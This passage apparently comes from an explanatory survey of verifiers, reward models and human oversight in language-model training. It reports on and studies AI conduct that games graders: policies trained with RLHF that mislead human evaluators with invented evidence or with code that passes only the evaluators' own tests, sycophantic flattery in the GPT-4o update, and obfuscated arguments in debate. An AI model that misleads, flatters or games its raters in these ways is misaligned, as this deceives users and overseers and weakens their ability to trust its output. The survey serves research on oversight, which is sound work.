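Retrying until the verifier accepts an answer doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. Each attempt at the harder question has a 4.5% chance of being right and accepted, and a 9.5% chance of being wrong and accepted. The first accepted answer is therefore right 32% of the time, however many attempts it takes. More attempts only raise the chance that the verifier accepts one.

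This can make a system less trustworthy as it answers more questions. Suppose a test has equal numbers of the two kinds of question. With one attempt at each, the verifier accepts a right answer on about 25% of the questions and a wrong answer on about 7%, and the system gives no answer to the rest. With unlimited attempts, it accepts a right answer on 61% and a wrong one on 39%. The system now gives about two and a half times as many right answers, but more than five times as many wrong ones.

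*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) notes that generating solutions until one is correct is appealing, but that the verifiers available for coding and reasoning, such as unit tests and language-model judges, accept some wrong solutions.

The formula is simpler when written with odds, because acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $t/f$. A ratio of 9 raises the odds from 1:19 to 9:19, which is the 32% above. Reaching 90% on the same question would require a ratio of 171. A verifier that accepted 90% of right answers could then accept only about one in every 190 wrong answers.

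If a verifier gives scores, raising the pass mark can get around this problem. Suppose that under a stricter mark it accepts only 30% of right answers but just 0.2% of wrong ones. The ratio is now 150, and an accepted answer to the hard question is right 89% of the time. However, it takes about 59 attempts on average to get one that passes, compared with seven under the old mark. Extra sampling can therefore improve accuracy if the verifier's highest scores are reliable.

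The ROC curve plots $t$ against $f$ as the pass mark moves. According to later theory by Dorner and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, the highest accuracy a system can reach depends on the part of this curve where false positives are close to zero. Tests that use little computation can't be used to predict how the verifier behaves there. AUROC, the measure of separation from the last section, averages over the whole curve, so two verifiers with the same AUROC could have very different accuracy limits. This might also be why the reward model in the repeated-sampling study stopped helping, since picking the top score out of 10,000 depends entirely on the extreme end of its scores.

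### Combining weak verifiers

Using several verifiers can also raise the ratio. If two verifiers each have $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ and err independently, both accept a right answer 81% of the time and a wrong one 1% of the time. On the hard question, an answer that both accept is right 81% of the time, compared with 32% when there is only one verifier. If both accept the same wrong answers, the second doesn't help.

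Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver on this idea. (They use "generation-verification gap" for coverage minus the accuracy of the chosen answers. A large gap in their sense is bad, whereas in Song and colleagues' sense it means that the verifier is helping.) A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver chose among them using 33 reward models and judges. The average results on four tests of maths, science and general knowledge were:

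| Way of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| One top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

The plain average did worse than the single reward model, so adding verifiers isn't enough. Weaver gives more weight to the accurate ones, and its main technique is estimating their accuracy with almost no marked answers. It turns each verifier's scores into votes for "right" or "wrong", drops the poor verifiers, and measures how often the others agree.

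Accurate verifiers agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do, so how often verifiers agree can show how accurate they are. In a simplified case, half of the answers are right and three verifiers make independent mistakes. If the first and second agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 60%, assuming that all three do better than chance. For instance, the first two agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2), which adds up to 0.74. Weaver solves a larger version of this problem. It needs marked answers for only about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate what share of the answers are right.

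The assumption that verifiers make mistakes independently is weak. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less than the one before, which they attributed to shared biases on hard examples. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

The choice of tests probably also makes the method look better than it is. Three of the four are multiple-choice, so a hundred samples contain only a handful of different answers. But Weaver also did well on the fourth, a set of maths problems without options. It scored 93.4%, compared with 83.0% for choosing the most common answer and 98.6% for a perfect verifier. As the ceiling calculation would predict, it had trouble with a harder set of competition problems, where few of the samples were right.

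### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

The calculations above treated $f$ as a fixed property of the verifier, but it also depends on which model wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, had Qwen2.5-72B mark maths solutions without a reference answer. It rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

The verifier is almost useless for checking Qwen3-32B's answers. Suppose an answer has an even chance of being right, and the verifier accepts every right answer. Acceptance would raise that chance to only 55% for an answer by Qwen3-32B, compared with 76% for one by the Llama model.

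The two Qwen models may share blind spots, which would make this pairing look worse than most. Concurrent work by Lu and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that verification worked particularly well between models from different families. But Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, each as both generator and verifier, on 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and nearly every verifier caught fewer errors from stronger generators in all three fields. A year earlier, Song and colleagues had found the same tendency with different models. For a fixed verifier, the gap shrank as the generator grew.

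The kinds of mistakes the models make seem to explain this. Weak models contradict themselves and make other errors that are easy to spot. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which produces a coherent solution with a wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for easily spotted errors, it found fewer in the solutions of stronger generators.

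As a result, checking helps weak and middling models the most. On a set of fairly easy maths problems, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model led the 9-billion-parameter version by 10.3 points. Filtering both models' answers with GPT-4o cut the lead to 2.5 points. With strong generators, even GPT-4o added at most 10 points as the checker, and replacing it with a 7-billion-parameter model made little difference.

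Song and colleagues found that bigger verifiers do help when the generator is fixed, with the gap growing as the verifier gets larger. They also tested models of increasing size that did both jobs, using the relative gap, which is the improvement divided by the room left for it (going from 80% to 90% gives a relative gap of one half). With some methods of checking, the relative gap on maths problems rose steadily with the computation used to train the model. So models don't necessarily lose the ability to check their own maths as they get better, at least up to about 72 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Checking works less well when the generator improves and the verifier stays the same.

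A fixed grader is usually in that position in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps changing in response to the grader's scores. But the fall from 68% to 17% is a comparison between two finished models. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured whether verifiers accept more exploitable errors as a single policy trains against them.

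## How does a reward model learn from human preferences?

The fixed grader in RLHF is a reward model trained to predict people's choices, so its score reflects correctness only to the extent that people choose correct answers. By mid-2025, the best reward models could usually pick the accurate answer out of four. But a reward model that does this well can still be a poor source of reward in training.

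The method goes back to work on robots and video games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons easier in some tasks. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward formula is hard to write by hand.

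Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had learned only from examples. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to all kinds of requests from OpenAI's customers and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

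### From choices to scores

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each request. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Each pair gives the reward model one training example, which consists of the request, the answer the contractor preferred, and the one ranked lower.

To build the reward model, developers start from a language model that can already answer requests. Its last layer turns the hidden activations into a number for every token in the vocabulary. Developers remove that layer and put in one that outputs a single number,

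$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ stands for the activations at the end of answer $y$ to request $x$. This is almost the linear probe from earlier, except that training adjusts the whole model as well as $w$ and $b$.

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects these scores to people's choices. It makes the chance that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depend only on the gap between their scores:

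$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training then looks for weights that give the recorded choices a high probability, by making this loss small on average:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

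Suppose the reward model gives answer $a$ a score of 1.2 and answer $b$ a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers $a$ is 0.73. If the person chooses $a$, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the label is reversed, the recorded choice had a predicted chance of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores more when the recorded choice was less likely, so the reversed label pulls the two scores together about 2.7 times as strongly as the original label pushes them apart.

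If 73% of people choose $a$ and 27% choose $b$, the training updates balance out when $a$ scores about 1 point higher than $b$. This gap reflects how often people choose an answer, not how much better it is. If three quarters of annotators prefer a well-written medical answer because they overlook a fatal dose in it, that answer will score about 1.1 points higher than the safe one.

People also often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If they chose independently, even a reward model that always sided with the majority could match an individual contractor's choice at most about 84% of the time. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for it by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. If someone mistakenly picks the response scored 6 points lower, the loss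 is then about 3 rather than 6, so the mistake distorts the scores less.

### What comparisons can't settle

Adding 5 to both scores in the example makes them 6.2 and 5.2, but the gap is still 1, so the predicted probability and the loss don't change. The same is true for any constant, and the constant can differ between requests because annotators only compare answers to the same request. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. This sets the overall level of the scores but doesn't determine how scores for one post compare with scores for another.

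A reward model's score therefore has no natural pass mark. If an answer to a history question scores 3 and an answer to a maths problem scores 1, the training data gives no reason to think the history answer is more likely to be right. If all ten answers to a question are wrong, one of them still gets the highest score. Best-of-N sampling doesn't need the missing constant, and neither does reinforcement learning that compares each answer with the average for its question, as in the 17 × 24 example, but a system that has to decide whether to answer at all does.

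Comparison data also leaves out who made each choice and why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of these customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for students from poorer families.

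In an invented example, 80% of the customers are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit each from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. The average benefit of mentioning the grants is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But 80% of comparisons go against mentioning them, so the reward model scores an answer that mentions them about 1.4 points lower than one that doesn't.

The researchers proved that, with enough data, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate,

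$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

where $A$ is the set of possible answers. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. It registers that somebody prefers an answer but gives too little weight to how much they care. This isn't always bad, since a system that followed the strongest feelings could end up serving a few extremists. If people's differences amount to similar random noise on every answer, the ranking by win rate also matches the ranking by average benefit. But no method of fitting can recover the average benefit in general, because comparisons don't contain the information.

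The same thing happens when one dataset mixes two standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a set of comparisons in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the model trained on both for 25.1%. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Judging answers by the bottom of that range cut the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

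### Right answers and better-sounding ones

Some annotators check the facts, while others choose the answer that reads better. The reward model's score mixes these standards, so it is unclear how much of the score reflects correctness.

Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether their larger reward model scored the edited versions higher. The model favored the edited version 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people did so 84.1% of the time. When the edit also shortened the summary, these figures fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. The model had learned to detect small changes in meaning, but it had also learned to favor longer summaries.

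*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, tests them on chat, reasoning and safety. Each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected answer, and a reward model gets the pair right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) objected that such benchmarks often take the good answer from a strong language model and the bad one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style.

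In RM-Bench, one model, GPT-4o, wrote nearly all the answers, both right and wrong. The wrong answers to chat questions contain planted factual errors. For maths and code, RM-Bench samples several answers and keeps one right and one wrong, using answer keys and unit tests to tell which is which. Each answer appears in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each of the three right versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. The "hard" comparisons are those where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

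In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

The top model in the October 2024 results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of those with matching styles and 46.6% of hard ones. On hard maths comparisons it was right only 28.4% of the time, so it usually scored the better-presented wrong answer higher. This bias isn't inevitable, though, since SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct did better on hard comparisons (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%).

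*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by giving the reward model one good answer and three bad ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and hadn't appeared in earlier tests. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The format alone would account for much of this drop, because a model that ranks the good answer above each bad one 90% of the time, independently, ranks it above all three only 73% of the time.

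The benchmark has six categories. Factuality and maths test correctness most directly. "Precise instructions" covers requests such as answering without the letter u, and "focus" tests whether the answer stays on topic. "Ties" uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green. These are some of the results from June 2025, in per cent:

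| Grader | Factuality | Maths | Precise instructions | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (older) | 69.9 | 62.8 | 42.5 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted as a judge | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

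The two Skywork models are the same size, but the newer one scores about 15 points higher on both factuality and maths. So preference-trained models can get much better at picking correct answers without getting bigger. They are still far better at recognising unsafe or off-topic answers than wrong ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro may lead in maths because it solves the problem before grading the answer, which a reward model that outputs one number has little opportunity to do. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models inherit mathematical ability from the language models they are built on. Their reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is known for its maths, beat those built on Llama 3.1 70B, a model ten times the size. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers often check a solution by working out their own.

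The factuality scores are somewhat uncertain because Malik and colleagues labelled an answer accurate or inaccurate when two language models independently agreed, and then spot-checked the labels. If both models were wrong about an answer, a reward model may lose marks for judging it correctly or gain marks for making the same mistake. The researchers checked every maths item by hand.

Since the Bradley-Terry formula turns scores into probabilities, researchers can also check whether a reward model is calibrated. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested the calibration of models on RewardBench 2 and found that well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, though the correlation was imperfect.

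### Accuracy and usefulness in training

For a developer choosing a reward model, benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well the resulting policy will perform with best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. That makes sense because best-of-N depends only on which answer the reward model ranks first.

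The link is much weaker in reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. Liu, Yao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, but they tested only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that the poor ones produced weak policies. Above a fairly low benchmark score, though, higher scores made hardly any difference, and reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

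In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain part of this. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy usually writes one of four answers. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, while a second scores them 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 and uses the rest of its range for nonsense that the policy never writes. If the order is right, both models are 100% accurate. The best answer is 0.45 above average under the first model and 0.015 above average under the second, so training with the first pushes the policy towards that answer 30 times as hard.

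They measure this spread by the reward variance, the average squared distance of a score from the mean over answers that the policy itself writes:

$$\text{Var} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x, y) - \bar{r}(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar{r}(x)$ is the policy's average score on question $x$. The time needed for a given improvement is provably at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is.

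To test the theory, they needed to know the true reward, so they let an existing high-quality reward model stand in for human preferences. They trained several new reward models on its choices, using different mixtures of answers, and then squeezed its own scores together to make a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance. After putting everything on the same scale, they used each one to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. Four of the reward models were:

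| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on answers from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training questions, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because the comparison covers only a handful of reward models, including one built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Early in training, some imperfect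 reward models raised the true reward more than training on it directly did. With longer training, their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. A later section covers this overoptimisation.

The table also shows that a benchmark can rank reward models in the wrong order for a particular policy, because it contains answers written by other models. The reward model trained only on the public dataset does better than the one trained on the policy's answers when both are tested on the public dataset, but worse when they are tested on the policy's own answers.

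This also means that no single reward model is best for every policy. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, on several policies, and the one that gave the largest true gain varied with the policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score spread its rewards the most and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not the largest true gain, because it often ranked worse answers above better ones. Malik and colleagues similarly found that results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even if the reward model was near the top of the benchmark. They advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of using the finished model.

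Researchers have since looked for better measures than plain accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some ranking mistakes do no harm in training, and gives more weight to the harmful ones. The weighted measure usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. On one benchmark, their accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with results after RLHF, while a score that also checked their reasoning correlated at 0.95. The models' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. Developers comparing the leading reward models may have the same problem, because those models' accuracies may be just as close together.

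## What if the people giving the labels cannot tell which answer is right?

If raters reward what convinces them, training makes answers more convincing, whether or not they are correct. There is evidence that this happens, including from a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew, though the best-known experiment had serious faults. Critics and debates can make raters more accurate, but the main experiments on these methods didn't test whether a model trained on the improved verdicts gives better answers.

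### Two ways to earn approval

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and a rater accepts right answers at a rate $t$ and wrong ones at a rate $f$. The policy's average approval is

$$pt + (1-p)f$$

The policy can raise its approval rate by being right more often, which increases $p$, or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which increases $f$. Suppose $p$ is 0.5, and the rater accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Raising $p$ by 10 points adds 3 points of approval, while raising $f$ by 10 points adds 5. On harder questions, where the policy is right only 20% of the time, the same increase in $f$ adds 8 points. A policy that has no way to find the right answer can raise its approval rate only by being more persuasive.

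The policy can mislead people without intending to, because a confident tone or an invented statistic may have earned it a high score.

### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 45 paid evaluators and two tasks that had known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

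For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy with a general reward model based on people's choices between chatbot answers on Chatbot Arena. They trained another with a reward model based on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They used two tests because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators matched each other (0.63).

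Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but the evaluators' verdicts changed a lot:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
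| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They put in no less effort after RLHF than before. They used their full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which those programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but evaluators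 could more easily see that it was wrong.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe. An earlier probe of this kind had an AUROC of 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but their probe did little better than chance on the RLHF model.

### Problems with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut the reading passages to about 480 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. So the policy had little chance to raise $p$, and the reward model couldn't have recognised a right answer if the policy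 had produced one.

They repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text was probably the main reason the original policy hadn't learned to answer correctly.

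Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that companies with less computing power may also have to shorten their training texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check it. The second point is a reasonable defence of the reward model's design, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the policy, which left the policy able to learn almost nothing but persuasion.

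In their replication, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the 28% of answers their model still got wrong became more convincing. They also didn't retrain the programming model. The original code had cut about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. Together, the two studies suggest that RLHF teaches a model to mislead when being right is difficult or goes unrewarded, and that this may happen much less when the model can find the right answer and the grader can recognise it.

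### Agreeing with the user

People may also reward an answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. When the user asked Claude 1.3 whether it was sure, it wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

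The researchers tested whether people's choices encourage this, using 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labelled the pairs for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from the labels. The model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

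The researchers also wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions, then had the reward model used to train Claude 2 score different replies. It scored a sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a bias toward detail, because the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but the sycophantic reply still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. These sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive, since the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

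Optimizing against such a reward model doesn't always increase sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling with it reduced two of the three kinds that Sharma and colleagues measured. Two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage.

Later work suggests that preference data encourages sycophancy only in certain situations, depending on the subject and how the annotators worked. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but that ties were common. The preference for validation was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

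### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

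The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not report any experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

Unlike paid annotators, users rate replies to their own messages. A man who asks about putting his savings into a friend's restaurant might give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up long before he learns whether the advice was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

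Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but this test relied on much the same signals as the new reward. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because of the users' response.

### Critics that point out flaws

When a task is near or beyond the limit of what experts can do, people may need a model's help to find errors, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. One way to provide that help is to train a critic, a model that reads a question and an answer and writes comments on what is wrong.

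In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a critic model called CriticGPT. They needed to reward good critiques without relying on raters to find the bugs, so they had contractors plant bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Each contractor described the bug and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and could easily tell whether each one mentioned the planted bug. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

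On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. Those contractors typically reported five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also false ones. To control this trade-off, the researchers sampled 28 critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest total score, which was the reward model's score plus a bonus for each point the critique raised. A smaller bonus favoured shorter critiques with fewer false complaints. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's comments could delete the bad ones. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false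 claims.

The researchers also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the critic had picked out the suspicious answers in the first group, but the result shows that the critic could find errors in existing training labels.

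McAleese and colleagues tested the critic only as an aid to judging. Training separate policies with and without the critic's help was too expensive, so they assumed that better labels would lead to a better policy. They acknowledge this could fail if the critic removes some human biases but introduces consistent ones of its own. Their tests also used mostly short pieces of code, but a bug in a large project may depend on several files.

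### Debate before a less informed judge

A rater who gets help from a critic still has to decide whether the criticism is sound. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable or less informed judge picks the winner. Each model can improve its chance of winning by exposing the other's mistakes.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters wrote arguments of up to 150 words in each of three rounds, and a program marked whether their quotations really appeared in the story. For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for an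 assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The accuracy figures were:

| What the judge has | Language-model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. In debates, this raised the language-model judges' accuracy, because the debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. In consultancy, where no opponent answers the arguments, it lowered accuracy. The experiment used only best-of-N sampling, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model on the judges' verdicts.

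*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use, where a person usually has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. It also notes that many errors in earlier consultancies with human judges happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

The advantage of debate is less clear outside this setting. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy, but they think consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They didn't find that debate was significantly better than letting the judge answer alone without the article, but they found some evidence that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more capable.

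Kenton and colleagues also tested an "open" version, in which a model chooses which answer to defend. The judges' accuracy suggests that training on their verdicts would be less likely to reinforce wrong answers under open debate than under open consultancy. McAleese and colleagues cite a 2023 progress update from Anthropic as showing that debate can work in reinforcement learning, but training models to debate successfully doesn't show that they become more truthful.

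A debate can also fail if neither side can locate the flaw in an argument. Suppose a debater supports a false claim with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step to attack, and a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of checking the bad one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites 2025 work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on when debate remains reliable despite such arguments. It also cites 2025 work by Engels and colleagues on how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability between a model and its overseer grows.

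### A strong student with a weak teacher

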